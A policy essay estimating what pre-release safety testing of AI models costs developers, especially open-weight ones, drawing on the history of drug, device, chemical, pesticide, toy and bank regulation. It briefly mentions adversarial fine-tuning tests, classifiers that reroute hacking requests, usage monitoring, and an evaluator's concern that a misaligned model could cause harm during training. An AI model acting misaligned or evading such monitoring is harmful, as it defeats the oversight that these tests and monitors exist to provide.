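A thorough test of an open-weight model includes attempts to alter it. Closed labs already do part of this when they test versions without refusals. An open release also calls for adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers train the model on harmful material and then measure it again. OpenAI ran such experiments on its gpt-oss open models, and METR reviewed the method. Public prices for this work are hard to find. If testers rented 1,000 H100 chips for a week to produce three altered versions, the chips would cost $420,000. Running the capability tests on all three versions would add between $0.1 million and $5.4 million, depending on the token budget. The high estimate for an open release would then be about $16 million.

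An open-weight developer cannot rely on hosted filters to help its model pass a safety test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as its most capable on cyber tasks. On Anthropic's servers, classifiers detect hacking requests to Fable and send them to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable performs about as well as Opus on cyber tests. If Anthropic published the weights, testers would have to judge the model without that protection. The model would then be much more likely to fail, although the test would cost little more to run.

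Openness also saves money. Before release, testers with the weights can make their own altered versions and run them on their own chips, while outside testers of closed models often share a single access point with tight usage limits, according to Axios. But the developer has to trust testers not to leak the weights. After release, an open-weight developer has no monitoring costs for copies that others run. OpenAI, by contrast, monitors all use of Astra in which the model can operate tools, "with significant compute cost". It also scans conversations for biological and hacking risks, reviews suspicious accounts and vets users who want fewer restrictions. These costs grow with use. If a service cost $1 billion a year to run and monitoring added 2%, the monitoring would cost $20 million a year, more than the high estimate for testing an open model. Alibaba and other open-weight developers that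 also sell access to their models still have this expense on their own servers.

### Compliance cost share at three budgets

How heavily a fixed cost weighs on a small developer depends on how thorough the programme is.

| Programme for one model | $100 million budget | $1 billion budget | $10 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork only, Rinehart's lowest estimate: $0.16 million | 0.16% | 0.016% | 0.0016% |
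| The Future Society's estimate: $0.9 million | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| Middle case: $5 million | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| High estimate, closed release: $10 million | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| High estimate, open release: $16 million | 16% | 1.6% | 0.16% |

In the United States, coverage thresholds remove most of the costs in the first column. An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run that reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $174 million at $2.50 an hour. A developer with a $100 million budget cannot afford that. Newer chips or lower prices could make it affordable, but a company with low revenue would then owe only a basic report and incident notices. Developers with $1 billion budgets can reach the threshold, but the larger duties apply to them only if their revenue passes $500 million. Almost every developer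 that pays for a full programme under the state laws therefore pays well under 2% of its budget for each model.

The European threshold is more likely to affect small developers. A training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $17 million by the same calculation, so a startup with a $100 million budget could afford one and would then have to test the model. It probably wouldn't need the $16 million programme, which is based on OpenAI's testing of a model it considers critically dangerous at hacking. A share of 1 to 5% seems more likely for a model well behind the frontier. That is a real disadvantage against OpenAI but seldom a reason to give up, unless the startup releases several such models a year. Most non-profits stay below the threshold and don't have to test.

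### A 30-day delay and a 90-day delay

Under the state and European laws, a test delays a release only if it takes longer than the developer's own preparations, which can easily happen. The Future Society assumed one to three months for an outside evaluation, while some testers told Axios that developers now give them only days. The federal review allows up to 30 days, and an earlier draft of the order allowed 90.

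The cost of delaying a model's release depends on how long the model stays competitive. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between closed and open models at four to eight months. If a new model earned money evenly over a period of that length, and competitors made it obsolete on the same date regardless of when it was released, each month of delay would lose the developer between an eighth and a quarter of the model's revenue.

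| | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's earnings lost | 12.5 to 25% | 37.5 to 75% |
| Loss if the model would have earned $100 million | $12.5 to 25 million | $37.5 to 75 million |
| Loss if it would have earned $10 billion | $1.25 to 2.5 billion | $3.75 to 7.5 billion |

These are upper limits, because a company can keep selling its previous model and some customers will wait. The suspension of Fable 5 in June is a partial check on them. It lasted 19 days, or 8 to 16% of such a period. Anthropic has not published what it lost, and it still had Opus 4.8 to sell.

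Even a 30-day delay could cost more than any test programme in the table. But the loss grows with the developer's earnings, so delay does not automatically favour large companies as a fixed fee does. A company that spends $100 million a year spends about $8 million in 30 days and $25 million in 90. Much of that pays for work on its next model, but a startup with six months of cash left would use up half of it in a 90-day delay. Moonshot, which would not have to wait, could also publish a comparable model before an American open-weight developer was allowed to release its own.

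Failed tests could make the wait longer. The Future Society assumed that nine in ten models trained with 10²⁶ operations would fail their first outside evaluation and need a second, with each round taking up to three months. If a developer could not release the model until it passed, the average wait would be 5.7 months, which is most or all of the time the model stays competitive. The Future Society's €1.4 million figure includes fees and salaries for the second round but not lost sales.

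Some evaluators want outside testing to happen during training instead of just before release, for safety reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote on X that a misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. Earlier testing would also shorten the wait before release, because testers would need to repeat only part of the work on the finished model.

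## Evidence from medicines and medical devices

The AI laws are too recent for anyone to have counted how many developers give up because of required tests, and estimates of what the tests cost do not show this either. Drug regulation has a much longer record. American companies have had to get new drugs past a government safety review since 1938, and Congress made the requirements much stricter in 1962. Economists have studied the effects ever since, partly because Britain did not follow until 1971, which allows a comparison.

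*Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers*, an article on risk regulation, distinguishes agencies that set standards for existing hazards from agencies that screen new products before sale. Its main example of a screening agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA is a better analogy for proposals, such as Anthropic's, to block AI models that fail a test than for current state and European laws, which do not require approval before a release.

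### The drug law of 1962

Under the 1938 act, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Then thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which ended automatic approval. Companies now also had to prove that a drug worked, and to submit animal results and a trial plan before testing it on people. The average review grew from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to the admittedly crude data in Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978).

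Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the law in 1973. He counted about 42 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from earlier demand for medicine, such as the number of prescriptions. He then projected the equation forward and attributed the whole gap between the projection and the actual count to the law. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, he also concluded that the law doubled the cost of developing a drug, that weaker competition cost consumers $50 million a year in higher prices, and that the drugs the law kept off the market would have prevented sickness and death worth a net $300 million to $400 million a year.

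The projection is the weak point of Peltzman's method because, as Grabowski and colleagues objected, it attributes to the law the effects of anything else that reduced the number of new drugs after 1962. Researchers may have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Better toxicology might have led companies to run more tests anyway. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that the number of adventurous drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

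Grabowski and colleagues therefore used Britain as a control. British companies worked with the same science and had experienced thalidomide more directly, but until 1971 they did not have to prove that a drug worked. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Leaving out a term for the years before 1960, their basic equation for American companies is

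log(N/E) = constant − 0.85D − 0.15T,

where N is the number of new drugs, E is research spending about five years earlier, D is 0 before the law and 1 after it, and T is the number of years since 1960. The 0.15 is the yearly decline in Britain, which they assumed would have occurred in the United States too. The 0.85 means that after 1962 the same spending produced only 43% as many new drugs, so each cost 2.3 times as much. Other versions of the equation put the increase at 1.8 times or more. By these estimates, the law caused over a third of the total rise in the cost per drug.

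The true effect may be larger, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market and so bore some of the American law's costs. But the British figures include only two years before 1962, a short period for judging a trend. The law probably raised costs substantially, but Peltzman's claim that it explains the entire fall in new drugs is much less certain.

### Which drug companies lost

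Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), examined who was still introducing new drugs.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of new drugs, by early sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

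The fall from 51 companies to 23 proves little, since fewer new drugs would mean fewer companies introducing one, even if the law affected all companies equally. The four largest companies provide better evidence, because their share of new drugs doubled while their share of all sales barely changed. The doubling happened only in the third period, so the data available in 1966 would have shown almost no shift towards the largest companies.

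Multinational companies could also sell a drug abroad while they waited for the FDA. Of 57 American discoveries that reached the British market in 1960–62, only 6 came out in Britain first or never came out in the United States. In 1972–74, 18 of 28 did. A small company could license its drug to a foreign seller, but it had to find one and negotiate terms.

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) estimated how FDA regulation had changed research productivity at companies of different sizes, with size measured by research spending. Thomas, who had also worked on the British comparison and the study of workplace and pollution rules, again used British trends to remove changes that had other causes. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and they gained more in sales from reduced competition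 than they lost.

This is the closest historical match to the theory that a costly test can benefit a leading company by driving out its smaller rivals. The comparison with the British trend controls for changes that affected both countries' industries, but not for some other change that hurt small American companies in particular. Thomas also measured the law's effects and did not study its supporters' intentions. The largest companies apparently gained from the law, but its main sponsor, Senator Estes Kefauver, had attacked drug companies over prices and alleged monopoly in the hearings that preceded it. It took the thalidomide disaster to get the law through Congress.

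Large companies also get their drugs approved faster. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested whether political influence was the reason, using 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. Unlike most earlier researchers, they included drugs that the FDA had not approved. They found no consistent evidence that political clout, measured partly by lobbying budgets, shortened reviews. The FDA's familiarity with companies that applied often explained 30 to 55% of the large companies' advantage. Much of the rest came from being early with a treatment, when patients were pressing hardest for approval. An agency that tests models from OpenAI and Google every few months could similarly become quicker with them than with a startup, even if nobody lobbied.

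### Medical devices, where the pioneer waits

The first company to seek approval for a new kind of medical device is at a disadvantage. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that these pioneers spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in FDA review than the companies that followed them, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimated the cost of the delay at at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Smith School of Business' account of an earlier working paper by Stern, reports that the delay was 16 to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself.

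Stern found that approval times had little to do with technical novelty. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which the FDA first approved in 1983. When modified versions received a new product code from 1998 on, they were delayed too, although the agency had years of experience with such devices. The lack of agreed criteria slowed reviews. After the FDA published guidance for nine kinds of device, later applicants' approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

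Small companies were less likely to be pioneers. In the working paper, the share of financially constrained companies was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. Small companies made up 6.9 to 17.2% of device pioneers, compared with 36.4 to 54.5% of drug pioneers. Stern considers this consistent with delay costing poorer companies more, although small companies might also avoid new kinds of device because the trials are expensive.

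This evidence partly contradicts the claim that safety reviews of AI models protect the leading company. If reviewers have to invent a test for each new capability, the company that reaches it first waits longest, and open-weight developers that follow benefit from the finished test. But an agency that had tested only closed models would have no settled way to judge an open one, so the first open-weight developer to submit a model might wait as long as the first maker of a new kind of device, even if its model were well behind the frontier.

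Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the reverse case, in which the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device but not for others. Among the types with relaxed rules, more companies entered the market, innovation increased and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. Innovation rose most among smaller companies and those with less experience of regulation. This supports Thomas's finding with evidence from a different product. A Cato Institute research brief on an earlier version, also titled *Regulating the Innovators*, concludes that deregulation can even improve safety. However, the devices were established types with known risks, so the results are a better argument for exempting older kinds of AI model than new ones.

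The EU introduced stricter medical device rules in 2017. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026), a review of research on those rules, concludes that the demand for evidence determines which companies can take part in the most regulated segments, rather than slowing the whole industry evenly. Certification typically takes 19 to 22 months, and manufacturers report moving first launches out of the EU. In May 2026 the European Commission set time limits for each stage of the assessment, which will apply from February 2027.

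### Fees, waivers and the rise of small biotech companies

Since the early 1990s, drug companies have paid fees that allow the FDA to hire more reviewers. In 2010, these fees covered 62% of the agency's processing costs (Danzon and Keuffel, *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, 2014). In return, the FDA aims to review most drugs within ten months, and those that address an unmet medical need within six. Critics worry that an agency that relies on industry fees could become too friendly to the industry. Danzon and Keuffel think the public has gained overall, because studies found that the benefits of faster review exceeded the harms from unsafe drugs, even under conservative assumptions about those drugs.

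In 2013 the US fee for a drug application with new clinical data was $1.96 million. US law waives it for the first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees, counting affiliates, and no drug on the market. Device makers with annual sales of up to $100 million pay reduced fees. This relief removes very little of the burden. Danzon and Keuffel cite estimates of $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion for developing one approved drug, so the fee is less than 0.2% of the cost. Critics dispute those estimates, but even if the true cost were a tenth as high, the fee would be under 2% of it. An AI law that waived only an agency's fee would similarly leave a startup to pay for most of its testing.

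The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical testing on drugs for rare diseases, and seven years without competition from similar drugs. By 1998 there were more than five times as many drugs for rare diseases as in 1979, while the number of other drugs had less than doubled. Some of the increase came from companies that registered a rare use of a drug they would have developed anyway.

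Small companies survived as innovators, although many were a new kind of company. *Pharmaceuticals and Biotechnology*, a chapter published by the National Academies, credits American institutions that supported university research and helped to turn it into "small, flexible, aggressively funded new firms". Instead of taking a drug all the way to patients itself, a biotech company can license a compound to a larger company that runs the trials, in return for an initial payment and more as the drug passes each stage. Large companies also buy small ones whose products suit them, as the NBER's *Economics of the Pharmaceutical Industry* describes. The device industry developed a similar division of labour. A contributor to the Institute of Medicine's *The Changing Economics of Medical Technology* (1991) wrote that many large corporations found it more profitable to buy small companies' innovations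 than to do such research themselves.

Testing had not become cheaper. The estimated cost of an approved drug rose from $138 million in the 1970s to $802 million in the 1990s. Small companies could still enter because investors and large partners paid, knowing that a successful drug would be valuable and protected by a patent. The damage that Thomas found therefore did not permanently keep small innovators out. But a company that sells its drug to Pfizer no longer competes with Pfizer, and an open-weight startup that had to sell itself to a closed lab might stop publishing weights.

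### What the tests prevented

Peltzman also asked whether the 1962 law had kept useless drugs off the market. He used ratings from hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association, and checked whether sales of new drugs fell as doctors gained experience with them. By these measures, less than 10% of new drugs were ineffective before the law, and the same was true after it, so most of the lost drugs would probably have worked. The FDA's commissioner replied in 1974 that important drugs had kept arriving at a fairly stable rate. Grabowski and colleagues doubted this because new drugs' share of total drug sales had fallen from 20% to 5.5%, which is hard to explain if only minor drugs had disappeared.

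Neither side could count the drugs that trials had stopped. In the 1950s about one in three compounds that entered human trials became a product, and after 1962 fewer than one in ten did. Some of the abandoned compounds were surely dangerous or useless, but companies also drop drugs that look unprofitable. Peltzman's sales test works only for harm that doctors and patients notice and can respond to. The test would be of little use for AI, because the victims of a biological weapon are not the customers of the model used to help build it.

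The most famous success of American drug regulation came under the 1938 act, before the 1962 law, when an FDA reviewer kept thalidomide off the market by refusing to accept the manufacturer's safety evidence. Grabowski and Vernon note that by the end of the 1950s, under the same act, companies were introducing a record number of new drugs, while reviews took seven months on average. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities resemble the 1938 safety review more than the 1962 requirement to prove that a drug works, so the evidence from 1962 probably overstates how much a pure safety test would deter AI developers, provided that the test does not expand as drug trials did.

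### What carries over to AI models

Drug companies and AI developers both test each product before they know how much it will earn, which is why small companies are at a disadvantage in both industries. Trials can cost a drug company hundreds of millions of dollars, while thorough testing of a frontier model costs about $10 million. On cost alone, AI testing should drive out far fewer companies than the 1962 law did. Delay may be a bigger problem for AI developers than for device makers. A device pioneer can absorb an extra seven months because it expects to have the market to itself for about three years or more, but an AI model may be out of date by then.

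Drug makers can also recover their costs. A patent keeps competitors from copying the drug, and since 1984 American law has extended patents by up to five years to make up for time lost to trials and review. Makers of generic drugs may rely on the original company's trials instead of repeating them, but normally only after a period of data protection. A closed AI developer gets similar protection by keeping its weights secret, which an open-weight developer gives up on the day of release. Legislators could not grant an open-weight developer a drug-style monopoly without restricting the copying that makes the model open. A tax credit for testing, like the one for rare-disease drugs, would not restrict copying.

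## Evidence from chemicals, pesticides and toys

Many industrial chemicals, unlike new drugs, have no patent protection, so a company that pays for safety tests competes with others selling the same substance. An open-weight developer similarly competes with cloud companies that host its model. The European Union made competing chemical companies share test data and split the cost. American pesticide and toy makers also had to pay for tests, and their experience provides further evidence of how testing requirements affect small companies.

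### Registering a chemical in Europe

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit data on its hazards, or it may not sell the substance. Larger volumes require more data. For some substances below 10 tonnes, data on physical and chemical properties are enough. From 10 tonnes the company must also assess whether people can use the substance safely, and from 100 tonnes the standard data include an animal study of effects on reproduction.

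Substances already on the market had three deadlines, with the largest volumes first. ECHA's *Final Segmentation Report* projected more small companies at the last deadline than at the earlier ones. The table compares the Commission's 2003 forecasts with later estimates. The estimates for the 2018 deadline date from 2015.

| Yearly volume | Deadline | Forecast cost | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
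| Over 1,000 tonnes | 2010 | €1.15 billion | €2.1 billion (range €1.1 to 4.1 billion) |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 2013 | About €580 million | €459 million |
| 10 to 100 tonnes | 2018 | €581 million | Up to €1.14 billion |
| 1 to 10 tonnes | 2018 | €295 million | €228 million |

The EU's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) explains that the first forecast left out companies' payments to each other for data, which are a cost to one company and income to another. Excluding these payments, the first two rounds cost about €2.3 billion.

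Registration also produced information that led to stricter classification of more than 700 substances that may cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm. Before the law passed, the European Commission estimated its health benefits at around €50 billion over 30 years, against costs of €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion. The benefit figure came from an illustrative scenario, and nobody has since measured the total.

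### What small chemical companies paid

In the 2013 round, registration cost an average of €66,000 per registrant. That is 3.3% of a year's sales for a company with €2 million in revenue and about 0.003% for one with €2 billion. Costs varied widely, and most were below the average.

The EU reduces registration fees by 35% for medium-sized companies, 65% for small ones and 95% for the smallest. But as with American drug fees, the discount applies to the smaller part of the cost. Fees made up only 14% of the cost of registering a substance in that round, so even the largest discount would remove about 13% of a typical bill. Discounts matter more for simple registrations by small firms, where the fee could be half of the total or more. Extra reductions introduced in March 2013 had saved small and medium-sized companies a total of €1.7 million by 2016.

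The European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), a study by consultants, found that compliance costs affected small and medium-sized companies more than large ones. It drew on a telephone survey of 1,076 companies and an online survey with 566 responses. About 30% of the online respondents had seen substances withdrawn from sale, and most of those affected switched suppliers or changed their recipes. Companies dropped substances that sold in small quantities at low prices, but also some with worrying hazards, whose withdrawal was part of the law's purpose.

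Nearly half of the companies surveyed moved research resources to compliance, and about a third reported delays in getting products to market. Some feared that rising costs would force small companies out or deter new ones, but these fears do not show that any companies closed. The Commission's review of the first round reported higher prices and more concentrated markets, while most companies in the 2013 round absorbed the cost rather than raising prices.

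These surveys have limits. Only 86 of the 566 online respondents supplied the figures behind the €459 million estimate. The consultants had trouble reaching the smallest companies, whose answers often differed from those of other companies. Companies that had already closed could not respond, so the surveys would miss these exits. The companies that did respond had a reason to exaggerate their costs.

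Registration totals are also inconclusive. Companies registered 21,550 substances by the final deadline, against a forecast of 30,000, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018). Companies may have withdrawn some of the missing substances or avoided registering them, or the forecast may have been too high. Pharma Intelligence's *Never Mind IUCLID* reports that small companies considered selling fewer substances or producing less so that they would not have to register. A company that makes 1.1 tonnes of a substance a year can cut production to 0.9 tonnes to avoid registering, much as an AI developer could end a training run just short of 10²⁵ operations.

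### American pesticide companies

In 1972 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to examine pesticides' long-term health effects and their effects on wildlife. The agency tightened its requirements gradually and finalised its field-testing guidelines only in 1982. A new pesticide could then need up to 70 kinds of test, which took several years and cost millions of dollars.

*Regulation and Firm Size, Foreign-Based Company Market Presence, Merger Choice* (Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo, 1994) tracks companies that did pesticide research and had either introduced a new product or ranked among the top twenty sellers. It divides them into two groups by worldwide pesticide sales in 1972.

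| | 1972 | 1980 | 1985 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller companies | 16 | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| Larger companies | 17 | 18 | 19 | 13 |
| Four largest sellers' market share | 49.6% | 39.4% | 38.5% | 48.3% |
| Foreign companies' market share | 18% | 21% | 28% | 43% |

Over the same period, environmental and health testing grew from 17.5% to 45.5% of the industry's research spending. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo estimated how testing affected the number of companies, controlling for research costs relative to sales, pollution-control spending, the industry's stage of growth and the value of farmland (a proxy for farmers' demand). They estimated that when testing's share of research spending rose by three percentage points, about one smaller company left the industry. The estimated effect on the number of larger companies was about half as big.

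By the equation's estimate, the growth in testing explains up to nine of the ten smaller companies lost, but 18 yearly observations are too few to separate the effect of testing precisely from other changes. Most of the ten left after 1982, by which time the EPA had finalised its guidelines. But herbicide sales had also almost stopped growing by then, and the value of American farmland was falling, from $304 billion in 1982 to $215 billion in 1989. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, since Thomas found the same difference between small and large drug companies.

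The "smaller" companies were those with smaller pesticide sales, and they included the oil companies Mobil and Gulf and the drug maker Merck. Mobil could have paid for the tests, but it sold its pesticide business to Rhone-Poulenc, a larger pesticide producer that could spread the cost over more sales. Meta or Nvidia could likewise afford to test an open-weight model and still decide that releasing it wasn't worth the expense.

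The established American producers did not clearly benefit from the loss of smaller competitors. Five of the ten largest domestic producers in 1974 had stopped selling pesticides by 1989. The combined market share of the four largest sellers fell slightly over the period, while the foreign share more than doubled. The companies that bought others tended to have large worldwide sales and a small American presence, so they were probably expanding into the American market more than protecting a dominant position there. An American producer that supported strict testing to weaken its rivals could easily have ended up selling its own business to a foreign company.

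*Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry*, a later paper by the same economists, Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo, examined which products the tests had kept off the market. It used 388 observations of individual companies from 1972 to 1991. A 10% increase in the estimated cost of required tests was associated with about 20% fewer new pesticides, and two other measures of strictness were associated with reductions of 15% and 16%. However, there was no significant effect in 1982–91 alone.

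The new pesticides also became safer. Of the 46 introduced in 1972–76, six had chronic toxic effects, compared with one of the 30 introduced in 1985–89. But new registrations for vegetables and other minor crops fell from 62 to 15 between the same periods, while those for major crops such as corn hardly changed. The tests apparently discouraged both dangerous products and harmless ones with few customers.

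### Mattel and the toy-testing law

In 2007 American companies recalled a series of toys contaminated with lead. Six of them came from Mattel, the country's largest toy maker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price (Kerr 2009, *Third-Party Safety Tests Not Required by Mattel*). The Handmade Toy Alliance, which represents small makers, counted 12.7 million recalled Mattel toys, including those recalled for other hazards.

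Congress responded in August 2008 with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. The act also required makers of all sizes to have an independent laboratory test their products for children aged 12 and under (Claims Journal, 2009). According to Crowell & Moring's *CPSC Votes To Extend Stay Of Certification and Third Party Testing Requirements*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) suspended compulsory testing for lead content, phthalates and the general toy standards for a year in January 2009, but kept it for lead paint, small parts, cribs and pacifiers.

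The act also let a manufacturer use its own "firewalled" laboratory, whose results are protected from company pressure, if the CPSC found that this would protect consumers at least as well as outside testing. *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (Ewell, 2009) presented the commissioners with a staff recommendation for seven such laboratories in July. By late August the CPSC had granted Mattel's request to test its own toys. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that the commissioners unanimously approved two more Mattel laboratories the following April.

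Small makers were angry that Mattel, the company at the centre of the recalls, could avoid outside laboratories. Learning Resources, a smaller toy company, complained in a sarcastic blog post, *CPSIA* (2010), that Mattel would do its testing "at a fraction of the cost". Any company with its own laboratories could apply for the same treatment, as Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs* pointed out, but a workshop with three employees doesn't have a laboratory.

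Congress provided some relief in August 2011, three years after the act, which was too late for any maker that had already given up. Makers with yearly consumer product sales of $1 million or less could skip certain outside tests for any product they made in quantities of 7,500 or fewer a year. They still had to meet the safety limits and get outside tests for hazards such as lead paint and small parts. The relief thus depended on both the size of the company and the seriousness of the hazard.

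### Did Mattel raise its rivals' costs?

The toy law clearly imposed unequal costs. If testing a design costs $500, it adds $2.50 per toy for a maker that sells 200 and a quarter of a cent for one that sells 200,000. Mattel probably reduced its cost further by testing in its own laboratories. The law also covered imports, so foreign makers could not undercut American ones by skipping the tests. Foreign AI developers could do so if a testing rule covered only domestic developers.

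The small makers' complaints are good evidence that testing burdened them, but not that it raised Mattel's prices or profits. Small makers who sell wooden trains at craft fairs do little to hold down the price of a Barbie doll, and Mattel's larger competitors could seek approval for their own laboratories. Independent testing was also competitive, with nearly 250 recognised third-party laboratories by the CPSC's count in a 2010 announcement. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier AI model.

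Mattel probably did not plan the law to hurt its competitors, since the act followed recalls that included Mattel's own toys. *Supplemental Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler* (2011), by one of the CPSC's commissioners, says Congress wanted companies to check that their products met the safety rules before selling them. Reason's *Plastic Politics*, an article critical of the law, reports that Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for the clause on companies' own laboratories. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because American lobbying disclosures give a company's total spending and the bills it worked on, not what it spent on a single clause.

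Even if Mattel did lobby for the clause, it was trying to reduce its own costs under a law that was coming anyway, not to impose tests on competitors. Either kind of lobbying widens the gap between large and small companies. An AI law could have the same effect if it accepted results from accredited in-house teams, because OpenAI and Google already have such teams, while a startup would have to pay outsiders. Evidence of commercial motives in AI lobbying could therefore lie in the exceptions companies request as well as in the rules they support.

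### Whether related AI models could share test results

REACH reduces duplicate testing through its "one substance, one registration" principle. Companies that sell the same substance prepare a joint set of data, and a newcomer can buy the right to rely on it, called a "letter of access". Companies must share existing animal studies. By the final deadline, companies had submitted about four registrations per substance, so one set of tests could support four registrations on average.

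Formal disputes were rare, with 61 by January 2017, but the price of access was a problem for some companies. The European Commission's 2015 study found that letters of access were a particular problem for small companies, and that some of the cost-sharing rules used in 2010 were unfair and discriminatory. At least one company complained that a competitor had refused it access to keep it out of the market. Since 2016 the EU has required companies to itemise the costs they want others to share. ECHA can also let a newcomer into a joint registration if the newcomer has made every effort to negotiate and the existing registrants have blocked it.

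Tests of what an AI model can do need not be repeated for each company that hosts an unmodified copy, because a checksum, a short code computed from a file, can show that the weights are the same. Hosts may still add different filters or tools, which would need their own tests.

A fine-tuned model differs from its base, so the closer comparison is "read-across", in which a chemical company argues that tests on one substance also apply to a similar one. The European Commission has criticised the quality of these arguments. A study it commissioned of 223 complex substances concluded that no general test of whether two substances are the same would work, and that each industry or substance needed its own criteria.

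For AI, test results on a base model's capabilities would apply to its derivatives better than results on its refusals, which can be removed. If the original developer also altered the model and tested those versions, the results could cover derivatives trained in similar ways. They would be weak evidence about a version that someone had trained much longer on virology data.

Sharing test results would mostly help companies that build on existing models such as Alibaba's Qwen, and those companies have few testing duties under current American laws. A company training a new base model, as Mistral or Reflection AI might, would have no earlier results to use. Reducing its costs would require sharing the means of testing, such as benchmarks and computing time, as well as the results.

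## Evidence from banks, listed companies and data protection

Drug and pesticide tests apply to a product, whereas much of what frontier AI laws require, such as safety frameworks and yearly audits, applies to the company. Banking, securities and privacy laws also regulate organisations, and researchers have measured how the costs of those laws vary with firm size.

### What compliance costs American banks

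*Scale Matters* (Dahl, Meyer and Neely, 2016), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used a survey by state regulators of what banks spent on compliance in 2014, including staff, data processing, accounting, consultants and lawyers. Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800, or 8.7% of their noninterest expenses (roughly, their running costs). Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets spent $1.8 million, or 2.9%.

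By these averages, the larger banks had about 33 times the running costs of the smallest but only 11 times the compliance costs, so compliance is only partly a fixed cost for banks. If it had cost every bank $163,800, the larger banks would have spent about 0.3% of their running costs on it instead of 2.9%. A model test that costs every developer the same would therefore burden small and large developers more unevenly than banking rules burden small and large banks.

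Dahl and colleagues examined the confidential ratings that examiners give to banks' management and found no sign that poorer compliance explained the larger banks' relatively lower spending. The best ratings tended to be more common among the larger banks.

The survey itself is less reliable. Small banks that want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate, and only 469 of the 974 banks that responded ended up in the sample. Staff time, which is hard to measure, made up more than 60% of the reported cost. A follow-up by the St. Louis Fed, quoted in Banking Exchange's *Reg burden hits small hardest*, gives the example of a loan officer who divides the day between compliance forms and finding customers. The follow-up covered more than 1,000 banks over three years and found a smaller gap, with compliance taking nearly 10% of running costs at the smallest banks and just over 5% at the largest.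 The average share jumped from 5.5% in 2014 to just over 8% in 2015, according to CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*. That jump suggests that the answers are rough, though new mortgage rules may explain some of it.

The gap has persisted, however. Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, examined the same survey from 2015 to 2024 for the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the regulators' association that runs it. In every year, the smallest quarter of banks attributed 11.0 to 15.5% of their staff costs to compliance, compared with 5.6 to 9.6% for the largest quarter. The difference was greatest for consultants, whom small banks presumably hire for work that larger banks do themselves. For legal costs, the difference was statistically significant in only one year. About one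 bank in ten responded each year.

Banks' behaviour provides a check on their answers. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, imposes additional rules on banks when their assets exceed $10 billion and again when they exceed $50 billion. A bank near one of these thresholds can avoid the rules by not growing, and it will give up more growth if the rules are expensive. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) estimated the cost of the rules from the number of banks that bunched just below the thresholds. The cost was substantial but significantly lower than banks' own estimates. These banks were mostly larger than those in the St. Louis study, so the result cannot be used to correct the 8.7% figure, but it is still a reason to discount what AI developers claim a law would cost them.

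### Dodd-Frank and the disappearance of small banks

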